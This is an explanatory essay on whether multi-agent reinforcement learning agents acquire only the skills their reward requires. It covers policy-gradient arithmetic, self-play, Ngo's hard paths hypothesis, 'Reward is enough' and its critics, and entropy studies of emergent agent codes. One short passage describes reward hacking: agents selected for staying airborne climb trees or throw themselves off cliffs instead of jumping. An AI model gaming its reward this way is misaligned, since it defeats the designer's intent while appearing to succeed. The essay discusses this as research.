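# Whether agents learn only the minimum skills their reward demands in multi-agent training

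## How agents are trained together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to build strong players of Go, poker and video games, and to coordinate robots in warehouses. The designer supplies a numerical reward, and training has to find the behaviour that increases it.

Agents sometimes also learn skills that no designer rewarded. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes the best-known case, a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI in which agents learned to build shelters out of boxes and to climb into them with ramps, although touching an object earned them nothing. According to the minimum-skill claim, agents acquire only the skills their reward requires, so these agents learned to use boxes and ramps because they needed to in order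 to win. Others think that competition and a rich environment produce many more skills than the reward requires. The disagreement is partly about how a training update affects a skill that earns nothing, which can be calculated for simple cases.

### Agents, rewards and games

An agent is a decision-maker that receives information about its environment and chooses actions that affect it. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a running example in which robots collect items on a grid. Each robot is controlled by its own agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may cover the whole grid or only the squares nearby. It then picks one of six actions (move in one of four directions, collect, or do nothing) and receives a reward, say 1 when a robot collects an item and 0 otherwise. An episode, or game, is one complete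 run from start to finish. The return is the sum of a game's rewards, which designers usually discount so that later rewards count for slightly less.

An agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions. The policy normally assigns a probability to each action, such as 70 per cent to moving left and 30 per cent to collecting. At the start of training, these probabilities are more or less random.

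With several agents, much depends on how their rewards relate. In a fully cooperative game, they all receive the same reward, as when every robot gets 1 for an item that any of them collects. In a competitive game, one side gains at the other's expense. Chess is purely competitive, with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Game theorists call it a zero-sum game because the two rewards always add up to zero. Many games combine cooperation and competition. If only the robots that lift an item get the reward, the robots compete for light items but must work together to lift heavy ones. In hide-and-seek, the two teams receive opposite rewards, while members of a team share theirs.

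### The policy gradient

In current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A policy gradient method changes those weights directly. The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy, the method estimates which small change of the weights would raise the average return, and it makes that change. Then the agent plays another batch. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who trained simulated bodies to wrestle and to take penalty kicks, give the general form of the change, which in full notation is

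E[A · ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it took, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave that action in that situation. ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of a in s. A is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average from that situation. E is the average over all the situations and actions in the games.

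Training adjusts an agent's weights to make each action more likely if the results that followed were better than usual, and less likely if they were worse. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the simplest version of this method as reinforcing good behaviours and making bad ones less likely.

A policy takes some actions more often than others, so training would favour those actions just because they are more frequent. The logarithm corrects this bias by dividing each update by the action's probability, as Albrecht and colleagues explain.

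Measuring returns against the agent's average serves another purpose, and it is easy to mistake for an extra reward. In expectation it changes nothing. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others by the same total. Multiply every action's push by the same constant and the pushes still cancel:

Σ π(a|s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting the average from every return therefore doesn't change the expected push, but it does reduce noise. Without the subtraction, an agent that got a high return by luck would receive a large push towards whatever it happened to be doing. In practice, a second learned function, often called the critic, estimates the average.

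Bansal's team and the hide-and-seek team both used a policy-gradient method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive for large changes to an agent's policy. In Bansal's setup, a favourable change in an action's probability earns no further credit beyond a fifth of the old value. This makes it safe to reuse the same batch of games for several updates.

### A box that may or may not matter

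For example, suppose an agent finds a box early in a game and either picks it up or walks past. The probability that it picks up the box is the sigmoid of a single weight, θ. At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for picking up the box and −0.5 for walking past. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent wins half its games, so its average return is 0.5, and the advantage is +0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss.

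| What happens | Advantage | ∇ log π | Push on θ | Share of games if the box never matters | Share if it decides one game in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the box, wins | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 25% | 27.5% |
| Picks up the box, loses | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 25% | 22.5% |
| Walks past, wins | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 25% | 22.5% |
| Walks past, loses | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 25% | 27.5% |

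When the box never affects the result, all four kinds of game are equally common. Half of them make the agent more likely to pick up the box and half make it less likely, so the expected change is exactly zero. But every single game still changes the agent's behaviour. An agent that picks up the box and happens to win becomes slightly more likely to pick up the next one, and these chance effects cancel only over many games.

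Now suppose the box decides one game in ten. In that game the agent wins if it took the box and loses if it did not, and it cannot tell in advance which game it is in. Picking up the box now wins 55 per cent of the time, and walking past it wins 45 per cent. The expected push is 0.25 × 0.55 − 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.025, towards the box. With a step size of 1, one such update raises the probability of picking it up from 50 per cent to about 50.6 per cent. This change is tiny, but the expected push stays towards the box as long as the box decides one game in ten, and over enough updates the agent ends up taking it nearly every time.

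The size of the push depends on how often the agent already tries the action. For a choice between two actions, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference in their expected returns, where p is the current probability of picking up the box. If the agent takes the box in only one game in a hundred, the push is about 25 times weaker than at even odds. If it never takes the box, there is no push, however useful the box would be. An agent can therefore fail to learn a skill that would earn a high reward because it never tries it. Bansal and colleagues faced this problem with their simulated bodies, which had almost no chance of winning a match by random movement. They added a reward for basics such as moving forward and standing up, and faded it out over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. The designers therefore rewarded walking directly for a while, unlike the tackling and feinting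 that came later.

In a hundred games, the useful box yields on average 55 pushes towards it and 45 away, but chance shifts that count by about five in either direction. A hundred games are therefore barely enough to distinguish a box that matters from one that does not, which is one reason researchers train on very large batches. Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 samples for each round of updates. Shared rewards make the noise worse. Albrecht and colleagues describe three robots that all attempt to collect something. Two of them succeed together, the third is too weak to contribute, and all three receive the reward, so the third robot's futile attempt gets a push as well. If the attempt has no effect, that push should average out eventually, but it may not do so within a single batch.

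Picking up a useless box usually lowers an agent's expected discounted return. If it delays a win by ten steps, the win is worth about 5 per cent less at the discount that Bansal and colleagues used, 0.995 per step, and the expected policy update makes the agent less likely to pick up the box. Training tends to remove habits that lower the return. If a habit has no effect on the return, the policy gradient by itself does not determine how common it ends up.

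All this gave the box a weight of its own, and in a neural network the same weights usually serve many behaviours. Suppose θ also controls whether the agent shuts doors behind it, and shutting doors wins games. The doors push θ up, and the agent picks up more boxes as a result, although boxes still have no effect on any game. Nothing in the return brings the habit back down either, because the push on the box itself is zero at every value of p. (Some designers add a term that rewards randomness in the policy, and that would pull the habit back towards even odds.)

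Updating a network for one situation can also make it worse in others. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent is learning to land a spaceship. The ship approaches from the right for several games in a row, and the updates specialise the network for that approach. When the ship next comes from the left, the network's estimates may be poor, and the updates that correct them can erase what the agent had learned about coming from the right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because one set of weights covers several situations. The network in this example estimates the value of actions, but a policy network also shares its weights across situations.

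The zero in the box example therefore shows only that the reward puts no pressure on the agent to learn a useless skill. The agent may still learn one during training.

### Self-play

The policy gradient averages over games against particular opponents, and what those opponents do may affect whether the box decides one game in ten or none. If the opponents are also learning, the value of a skill can change during training. A sequence of new challenges that arises this way, without a designer setting them, is called an autocurriculum.

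The choice of opponents is therefore a large part of the training design. The most common choice in competitive games is self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it in much the same way. The term is also used more loosely for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm, and Albrecht and colleagues call the stricter kind "policy self-play" to distinguish it. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s that reached the level of human champions, was an early success of the stricter kind.

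An agent that plays against a current copy of itself always faces an opponent of equal strength. Let u(π, π′) be the expected return of policy π when it plays against π′. In a symmetric zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so u(π, π′) = −u(π′, π). If both sides use the same policy, then u(π, π) = −u(π, π), so u(π, π) = 0. This holds at every skill level, so nobody has to measure the agents' skill or arrange a series of progressively stronger opponents.

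Matching agents with opponents of similar strength helps because of the advantage term. If an agent always loses to an opponent, or always wins, every return equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. If it wins with probability q, the variance of its returns is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. Bansal and colleagues point out that an environment full of opponents at an agent's own level has the right difficulty, whatever that level is.

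The proof covers only exact copies in symmetric games. For the asymmetric game of penalty kicks, Bansal and colleagues trained separate policies for the kicker and the goalkeeper. Separate learners can become unequal in skill even when their roles are the same. When the team trained agents only against the newest version of their opponent, one agent became more skilled early on and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better. Agents no longer faced opponents of exactly equal strength, but training was more stable and the policies were more robust.

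An even match does not guarantee progress either. Two copies of an agent that always play rock in rock-paper-scissors are evenly matched. Training can move both to paper, which beats rock, then to scissors, which beats paper, and then back to rock. The agents can repeat this cycle without getting any better at the game.

### Testing a trained agent elsewhere

An agent that plays its own current copy in a symmetric zero-sum game has an expected return of zero throughout training, so its score is a poor measure of what it has learned. Experimenters therefore also test trained agents on other tasks. Transfer occurs when earlier training improves an agent's performance on a task that was not part of that training. Fine-tuning trains the agent further on the new task, and it reveals transfer if the agent learns faster, or ends up better, than a fresh network given the same training. Zero-shot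 testing runs the agent on the new task with its weights fixed, so the agent must have learned any skill it shows there during earlier training.

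## What "the minimum the reward demands" can mean

The claim that agents learn only what their reward demands can mean at least four things. An experiment can refute one without refuting the others, so each needs its own name and test.

| Name | The claim | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every skill pays | Each skill of a trained agent raises its return | Experimenters switch a skill off and the return stays the same |
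| Cheapest strategy | Among the strategies that earn the reward, agents settle on the one that training finds most easily | Agents settle on a costlier strategy although a cheaper one earns as much |
| Only where rewarded | Skills work only in the situations that earned reward in training | A trained agent beats a fresh network on a new task |
| First adequate skill | Training stops at the first skill that earns a decent return, even where a better one would pay more | Agents move on to the better skill |

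To test whether a skill raises the reward, experimenters can replace the action it depends on with doing nothing and replay the games against the same opponents. Small effects are hard to detect this way. If the agent wins about half the time, detecting a one-percentage-point difference at two standard errors takes about 20,000 games with the skill and 20,000 without. Skills can also substitute for each other. If an agent can cross a wall either by using a ramp or by stacking boxes, a tester who disables one skill at a time would conclude that both are useless, although the agent needs one of them. And a trick that beat early opponents may persist long after later opponents have learned to counter it. The weaker claim that every skill raised the reward at some point in training could still hold, but experimenters can check it only if they saved old copies of the agents.

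The claim that agents learn the least demanding winning strategy needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on what the agents end up doing. Experimenters could block all the winning strategies but one, count the games an untrained network needs to find it, and repeat this for each of the others. They could also measure the size of the smallest network that can carry out each strategy, but the two measures can disagree. A very small network can wait fifty steps beside a door until it opens, but an agent that moves at random will hardly ever do so.

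The policy gradient has no threshold above which a return counts as good enough, so it does not stop agents at the first adequate skill. The push towards the better of two actions stays above zero however good the current habit is. But the switch can take a very long time. Suppose one skill earns an average return of 0.8 and another earns 1, and treat the choice between them as a single action. With a step size of 1, an agent that starts by using the better skill in one game in a hundred uses it half the time after about 540 updates. Starting from one game in a thousand, it needs about 5,000 updates, and from one in a million, about 5 million. One in a million is roughly the chance of making ten correct moves in a row when the agent picks each with probability one quarter. These figures leave out noise, and in practice most batches in the one-in-a-million case would contain no example of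 the better skill. So agents may well get stuck at a mediocre skill, but if they do, it is because they almost never try the better one.

### A claim that no result could contradict

Suppose agents trained to win a game learn to throw boxes at each other. Someone who believes the minimum-skill claim can conclude that winning demanded throwing, but if the agents had never thrown a box, the same person could have concluded that it didn't. The claim fits both results because nobody worked out beforehand what winning demanded.

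We can also always find a reward that fits an agent's behaviour. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, grant that a designer can in principle induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward. The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, a well-known example that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) traces to Ng and Russell. We therefore learn nothing about an agent from knowing only that its behaviour maximises some reward.

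Biology has a similar problem with "survival of the fittest", which is empty if the fittest are whichever organisms survived. One answer defines fitness as a propensity to reproduce, much as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. *Fitness as a Function* records the objection that solubility hardly explains why sugar dissolves and at best points to an explanation. The explanation itself would have to describe the properties of sugar and water that make sugar dissolve. Likewise, a useful account of what a reward demands has to come from the game, before any agent has trained in it.

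By one definition, a skill is necessary for a return of r against given opponents if every policy that reaches r against them uses the skill. In a small game with ten situations and three actions in each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and a computer can check them all. In a larger game, researchers can make the boxes immovable and train fresh agents. If these agents still reach r, moving boxes was not necessary. If they fall short, this is weaker evidence that it was necessary, because training may have missed another way to reach r.

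Which skills are necessary depends on the level r. An agent may need a skill to win 90 per cent of games against some opponent but not to win 60 per cent. In self-play the expected return is zero at every level of skill, so r has to refer to a fixed opponent. Researchers also have to decide in advance how much training to allow, which skills to look for and how to recognise each one. Otherwise they can always find or redescribe a skill afterwards to suit the claim.

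### The written reward and the training pressure

Whether a skill increases an agent's reward depends on the environment and the other agents, as well as on the reward the designer writes. Together, these create the training pressure to learn some skills and not others. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games through self-play, had the same written reward in each game, which was 0 until the last move and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. According to Silver and colleagues, it learned to balance influence and territory in Go and learned about the mobility of pieces in chess, though the written reward mentioned neither.

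It is just as easy to write a reward that names a skill and puts no lasting pressure on it. Let Φ(s) be 1 when the agent stands beside a box and 0 otherwise, and pay the agent an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from situation s to s′, where γ is the discount. Each payment for arriving at a box is cancelled by a later charge for leaving it, and over a long run the discounted extras add up to

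Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

which is zero if the agent starts away from the boxes. The total is the same whatever the agent does in between. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this construction, known as potential shaping, in one of its proofs. The written reward now mentions boxes, yet it ranks all policies exactly as before. (It may still change how training goes, because the agent gets feedback earlier.) Whether a skill appears in the reward is thus a poor guide to whether it pays.

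### Ngo's argument about environments

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave an argument that sounds much like the minimum-skill claim. His subject in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that can handle as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. The argument runs as follows:

1. If designers build few assumptions into a network and train it with methods like today's, its environment mostly determines what it learns.
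2. Training scores a network on particular tasks. Designers have no principled way to reward it for doing well on tasks it has never seen, and they cannot train it on every task that matters.
3. Researchers have repeatedly expected a task to require general intelligence and turned out to be wrong. Chess, Go and the strategy video game StarCraft all produced agents that were good at the game and at nothing else.
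4. So environments that lead straightforwardly to general intelligence may well be rare.

Ngo calls this conclusion the hard paths hypothesis. The opposite view, the easy paths hypothesis, is that there are many environments where general agents do far better than narrow ones and where training can easily produce general agents. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that the hard paths hypothesis can be true even if a general agent would be the best agent in most environments. Training follows whichever improvement is steepest at the moment, and that path may lead to a narrow skill and end there.

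Results from game-playing AI support the claim that skills work only where they earned reward. They give little support to the claim that training stops at the first adequate skill, since AlphaZero kept improving well past the level at which it could beat any human. They also show how badly people can judge what a task demands. Researchers predicted that chess would require general intelligence, and they were wrong.

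Humans became generally intelligent although nobody designed their environment for it, which is an obvious objection to hard paths. Ngo replies that only intelligent observers can ask whether their environment was sufficient. They would all find that it was, whether half of all environments produced such observers or only one in a trillion did. The observation is equally likely in both cases, provided that the universe contains some observers, so it favours neither hypothesis. This argument depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence. Some philosophers give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, and by that rule human intelligence is evidence for easy paths.

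Ngo also imagines giving the members of some animal species as many neurons as a human has, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting only their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most species would gain narrow skills useful in their own surroundings and would never do advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to need language, and many have bodies that cannot use complex tools. Human ancestors had large groups, long childhoods, dexterous fingers, cooked meat and much else, and if all of these were needed together, a designer will find the combination hard to reproduce. He admits that this thought experiment is also partly subject to the observer problem, because whatever helped humans may have helped their relatives too.

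### Objections, and what GPT-3 changed

One commenter denied that environments were holding the field back. Lack of a good simulator had never been the obstacle in Go, and agents still struggled with Atari games that had been available for years. Ngo answered that he was thinking of the coming decades, and asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had algorithms from ten years ahead and 10,000 times the computing power. The dispute has continued in other forms. For example, Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the argument that better training environments will push AI progress above its existing trend.

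Another commenter thought that the comparison with evolution was unfair. The ability to speak is of little use until others can understand, and vice versa, so evolution had to produce both abilities at once, whereas an AI can learn from text that humans have already written. Ngo accepted this and changed the essay. The same commenter doubted that the environment mattered more than the design of the network, since some designs learn much more than others from the same data. They suggested that a better design might become generally intelligent if trained on the same text as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-predicting language model. Ngo and Shah both leaned towards thinking that the environment mattered more. They thought that if a model could predict text well without being able to reason, this would suggest that the task doesn't require reasoning.

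In a sufficiently complex environment, an agent meets so many different situations that narrow solutions may stop working, and the complexity itself would push it towards general ones. If so, results from chess and Go are weak evidence about what agents learn in more complex environments.

Hard paths had been one of Shah's main reasons for expecting AGI later than many of his colleagues did. Because GPT-3 was quite general, he put more weight on the possibility that designing an environment would not be so hard, and he brought his forecast forward. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, and later language models have strengthened that evidence. Because he doubted that GPT-3 could reason, Ngo still saw a parallel with the game-playing programs, though a much weaker one.

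### Behaviour that the reward does not name

Earlier in 2020, Ngo made a prediction in *Multi-agent safety* that seems to contradict all this. He expected that when agents train together in a large simulated world, their most intelligent behaviour "won't be directly incentivised by their reward functions". In his example, agents are rewarded for gathering virtual food. To gather more than their rivals, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions, and these skills would be far more interesting than gathering food.

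The two essays are compatible because this prediction concerns the written reward. A reward for food doesn't mention coalitions, but an agent that forms one eats more, so every skill in the example may still increase its reward. The hard paths hypothesis concerns training pressure and how rarely an environment makes general skills both rewarding and reachable. A world full of competing agents might be one of those rare environments, and Ngo lists such worlds among the candidates. *Multi-agent safety* also cites the narrowness of agents trained on Go and StarCraft as evidence that it's hard to find a suitable series of training tasks.

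He does give up one version of the minimum-skill claim for agents from such a world. Evolution selected people for almost none of the tasks in a modern economy, yet people learn them in a few years, and he expects agents with the right cognitive skills to need similarly little fine-tuning. Their skills would then work well outside the situations that earned reward. The analogy with humans can't settle whether skills spread like this, so experiments on transfer are needed.

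### "Reward is enough"

Silver and three colleagues at DeepMind took the idea of simple rewards in rich worlds much further, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. If an agent gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects, collecting as many as possible may require it to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and perhaps found a company. Many other rewards would lead to much the same abilities, so the exact choice of reward may hardly matter.

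Silver and colleagues hold that a good enough learner will acquire any ability its environment keeps demanding. The minimum-skill claim is nearly the converse, that an agent acquires only the abilities its reward demands. Both claims could be true, or either one alone. For example, an agent might learn every ability its reward demands and many others, which would fit the first claim but not the second.

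"Reward is Enough" argues that an optimal pebble collector would have these abilities if they are necessary for collecting the most pebbles. This doesn't explain how an agent would acquire them. The paper offers no guarantee on how much experience an agent would need, and it accepts that learning will fail in some environments. It separately conjectures that powerful agents will in practice become intelligent in complex environments, and the hard paths hypothesis threatens only this conjecture.

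In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objects that the proposal is circular. As he reads it, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to maximise reward and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the student in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. The charge is fair for some of their examples, such as the inference that a squirrel's hunger demands planning and social intelligence, since everyone already knows that squirrels hide nuts. It is less fair for the pebbles example, because someone could fix the reward and environment first, list the abilities they demand, and then see which ones appear. This reply does not answer Roitblat's second objection, that reward selects among behaviours an agent already produces and cannot create new ones, just as a mouse thrown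 into a cave does not learn to fly like a bat.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward may produce intelligence but deny that a single number is an adequate reward. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. If the weights on the goals add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, while the balanced one scores 4. A weighted sum therefore never favours the balanced policy, even if the designer wants it.

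Their point about generalisation matters more here. They argue that an agent trained on one reward may cope with new situations but has no basis for adapting to a new task, because it has only ever seen its current reward. This gives a reason for the "only where rewarded" claim, and it holds for an agent that gets no information about the new task, since the agent can't know what is now rewarded. The reason is less convincing once fine-tuning begins, because an agent that learned to walk to collect pebbles has to find out that shells now earn the reward but may not have to learn to walk again.

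### Why there might be surplus skills, and why there might not

Shared weights are one source of skills that earn no reward, as with the doors and boxes in the earlier example. Roitblat uses a comparison that the biologists Gould and Lewontin made famous. The architect of St Mark's in Venice chose arches, which unavoidably left triangular spaces between them, called spandrels, and these were decorated only afterwards. An agent's by-product skill could likewise become useful later, in a game the agent wasn't trained for.

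An agent may also keep harmless skills from an earlier stage of training as long as later updates don't overwrite them. Some skills are useful for so many goals that they exceed the minimum only in a narrow sense. Moving around and handling objects helps an agent earn nearly any reward in a physical world, so an agent that learns these skills for one reward is partly prepared for the next.

On the other hand, an agent that isn't rewarded for moving towards a useless skill is unlikely to learn a long and precise sequence of actions by chance. Agents also have limited capacity, and Silver and colleagues note that a rich environment contains far more to know than any agent can hold. A small network that uses weights for a useless skill has fewer left for useful ones, and then the skill does lower the return. If capacity is the main limit on surplus skills, larger networks trained on the same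 game should keep more of them, which experimenters could test.

Agents may not need even the skill their designer expected if a shortcut earns the reward. A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* imagines a designer who wants agents to jump and so selects those that stay off the ground longest. The agents instead learn to climb trees or throw themselves off cliffs.

Two experiments that the Alignment Newsletter summarised in 2020 suggest how little an agent may need to retain. Yujin Tang and colleagues trained agents that could attend to only a few patches of the screen. These agents matched the best results on visual control tasks with about a thousandth of the weights of a competing design, and changes to irrelevant parts of the picture hardly affected them. But Tang's team built in the narrow attention, so the result doesn't show that an unrestricted network would ignore the rest. In a more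 telling comparison, Denis Yarats and colleagues trained one network on reward alone and another that also had to reconstruct the images it saw. The true state of the environment was easier to recover from the second network, and what it had learned carried over to other tasks to some extent. The network trained on reward alone had apparently kept less information about its surroundings than it could have.

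## Messages between agents: a minimum that can be measured

Researchers can't tell whether agents learned more than they needed without knowing how much they needed, and in most games nobody can calculate that. Signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, are an exception. A sender sees something and sends a message to a receiver, which acts on it, and both earn a reward if the action is right. Nobody tells the agents what any symbol means, so they have to develop a code during training. The designer decides what the receiver has to find out, which fixes the least information that a successful message can carry.

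*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) used two such games to test whether trained agents send more than this minimum.

### Entropy and the lower limit

Entropy measures how uncertain we are, on average, about something that can take several values. If the value x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero when only one value is possible and largest when all values are equally likely, as *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely messages have 3 bits. If a sender uses one symbol half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, its messages have 1.5 bits. If it always sends the same symbol, its messages have 0 bits, however many symbols it could have used. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the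 uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once we know Y.

Let i_s be what the sender sees, m the message, i_r anything the receiver sees for itself, o the receiver's answer and l the correct answer. When researchers test the agents after training, each agent always picks its most probable option, so chance plays no part in its choices. Then

H(i_s) ≥ H(m) ≥ H(m|i_r) ≥ H(o|i_r) ≈ H(l|i_r)

1. H(i_s) ≥ H(m), because the sender works out the message from its input. It may send the same message for two different inputs, but it never sends two different messages for the same input.
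2. H(m) ≥ H(m|i_r), because knowing what the receiver sees can reduce our uncertainty about the message and, on average, never increases it.
3. H(m|i_r) ≥ H(o|i_r), because for any given i_r the answer depends only on the message, so it can't vary more than the message does.
4. H(o|i_r) ≈ H(l|i_r), because successful agents nearly always give the correct answer.

The entropy of the messages therefore lies between the amount of information the receiver needs and the amount the sender has. The reward is the same anywhere in this range.

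### Guess Number

In the game Guess Number, the sender sees a random number from 0 to 255, written as eight bits. The receiver sees the last k bits and must output all eight, so it needs the other 8 − k from the sender. The sender sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024, enough to give every number its own symbol.

When k = 5, the receiver lacks three bits, which can form eight equally likely patterns, so the minimum is −8 × ⅛ × log₂ ⅛ = 3 bits. A sender can reach this minimum with eight symbols, each standing for 32 numbers. A sender with a separate symbol for each of the 256 numbers would send 8 bits and earn the same reward.

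Any information in the message beyond 3 bits must repeat something the receiver already knows. Once the five bits the receiver sees are fixed, the message can vary only with the three the receiver doesn't see, so H(m|i_r) is at most 3 bits, and a perfect code needs all 3.

Kharitonov's team trained agents with three methods. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, trains both agents only on whether the answer was right. The stochastic computation graph method trains the sender in much the same way but lets the receiver learn directly from the errors in its answer. The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces the symbol with a blend of symbols during training, so corrections can pass from the receiver back into the sender's weights.

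With all three methods, the entropy of the messages stayed close to 8 − k whenever the receiver lacked at least one bit. It rose with each bit the receiver lacked, although the sender always saw all eight bits and nothing in the reward discouraged it from sending them all. Two of the methods, including REINFORCE, even added a bonus for randomness in the sender's choices, which favours higher entropy.

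Kharitonov and colleagues analysed only runs that reached an accuracy above 99 per cent. More than half the runs did so with Gumbel-Softmax and with the stochastic computation graph, but only about a fifth did with REINFORCE, which uses reward alone. In the rest of the REINFORCE runs, the agents failed to learn the code that the task required. Selecting successful runs also excludes codes with entropy well below the minimum, because they can't reach 99 per cent accuracy. The informative result is that successful codes were not far above the minimum either. The selection could have removed wasteful codes too, but the failed runs that the team plotted sometimes had more entropy than the successful ones and sometimes less.

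### Why the extra information disappears

In the successful runs that the team followed, the entropy of a sender's messages generally fell towards the minimum if it was above it before training, and rose if it was below. So the agents didn't stop at the first code that was rich enough. In some runs, entropy fell while accuracy held steady or improved.

The reward doesn't penalize extra bits, so it isn't obvious why the agents drop them. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating on a richer code. That is plausible, because the receiver has fewer chances to learn each symbol when there are more of them. With k = 5, it meets each symbol of an eight-symbol code in one game out of eight, but each symbol of a 256-symbol code in only one game out of 256. A wasteful code would therefore reduce the agents' reward while the receiver is still learning it, but not afterwards.

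The pressure was stronger when training came closer to using separate symbols. In Gumbel-Softmax, a setting called the temperature controls how much the symbols are blended. Lower temperatures blend them less and consistently gave lower entropy.

In the team's other game, the sender saw a picture of two handwritten digits side by side, and the receiver had to name the class of the two-digit number from the message alone. The class was the remainder when the number was divided by the number of classes, which ranged from 2 to 100. With two classes, the receiver only has to know whether the number is odd or even, so the minimum is 1 bit. With 100 classes, the minimum is about 6.6 bits, and the vocabulary could carry 10. Only Gumbel-Softmax worked consistently, in about 80 per cent of runs, and again the successful codes tended to be close to the minimum. Adding layers to the receiver made little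 difference, so the sender wasn't sending simple labels just because the receiver was too weak to work out the class itself.

This pressure can also stop agents from learning something that training rewards. The researchers gave half the training pictures random labels, so a perfect training score required memorising those labels. The agents began to memorise the random labels at a temperature of 10, but learned only the true labels at a temperature of 1.

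Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, ran 411 signalling games with randomly chosen settings. More accurate agents tended to have codes with higher entropy (a correlation of 0.57), but the pattern was too loose for the researchers to call it strict entropy minimisation. The games differed greatly in how much there was to communicate, so this is a rougher test than Guess Number. Kharitonov's results also moved further from the minimum when messages could contain several symbols and many more messages were possible.

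### When the receiver needs nothing

At k = 8 the receiver sees the whole number, so the minimum is zero bits, and a sender that kept to the minimum would send the same symbol every time. But the messages still carried considerable information about the number.

To test whether the receiver used the messages, Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled them across all the numbers and gave the receiver the wrong message alongside its own correct input. Its accuracy barely changed if it already had all the bits. When bits were missing, the same shuffling reduced the receiver to guessing, which at k = 5 succeeds at most one time in eight. So the receiver relied on the messages only when its own input was incomplete.

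If the receiver ignores the messages, training does not, on average, push the sender towards any symbol, as with the agent whose box never affected a game. A rich code also creates no coordination problem, because the receiver does not have to learn it. Surplus information can therefore persist in the messages.

This result refutes the strict claim that every skill increases reward, since the agents did just as well when the researchers removed the information. But the sender may not have learned to send that information. Untrained senders in the other versions of the game already sent different symbols for different numbers, so this sender may just have kept the behaviour its random starting weights produced. The exception therefore shows that training can leave useless behaviour in place, but Guess Number can't show whether training also builds elaborate useless skills.

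### Codes that work only on familiar objects

Agents can earn full reward with a code that is of little use elsewhere. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents with REINFORCE on a question-and-answer game. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, which vary in colour, shape and style, with four options for each. The questioner can't see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. Each agent speaks twice, one symbol at a time. The team trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

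| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used the two symbols it sent as a serial number for the object. This fails on a new object, which has no agreed number. When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answerer had 12, the questioner used its first symbol to convey the task, but the answerer's second symbol had no meaning apart from its first. Only the most restricted version produced a compositional language, in which each symbol has its own meaning and the meanings combine. For example, when the questioner asked about colour, the same answer always meant blue.

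The serial numbers used more bits than the task required. Identifying one of 64 objects takes 6 bits, whereas two attributes with four values each need only 4. But with serial numbers, the agents didn't have to agree on what the questions meant. In the most restricted version, two answers from four symbols allowed only 16 combinations, which is exactly enough for every pair of values but too few to give each of the 64 objects its own number.

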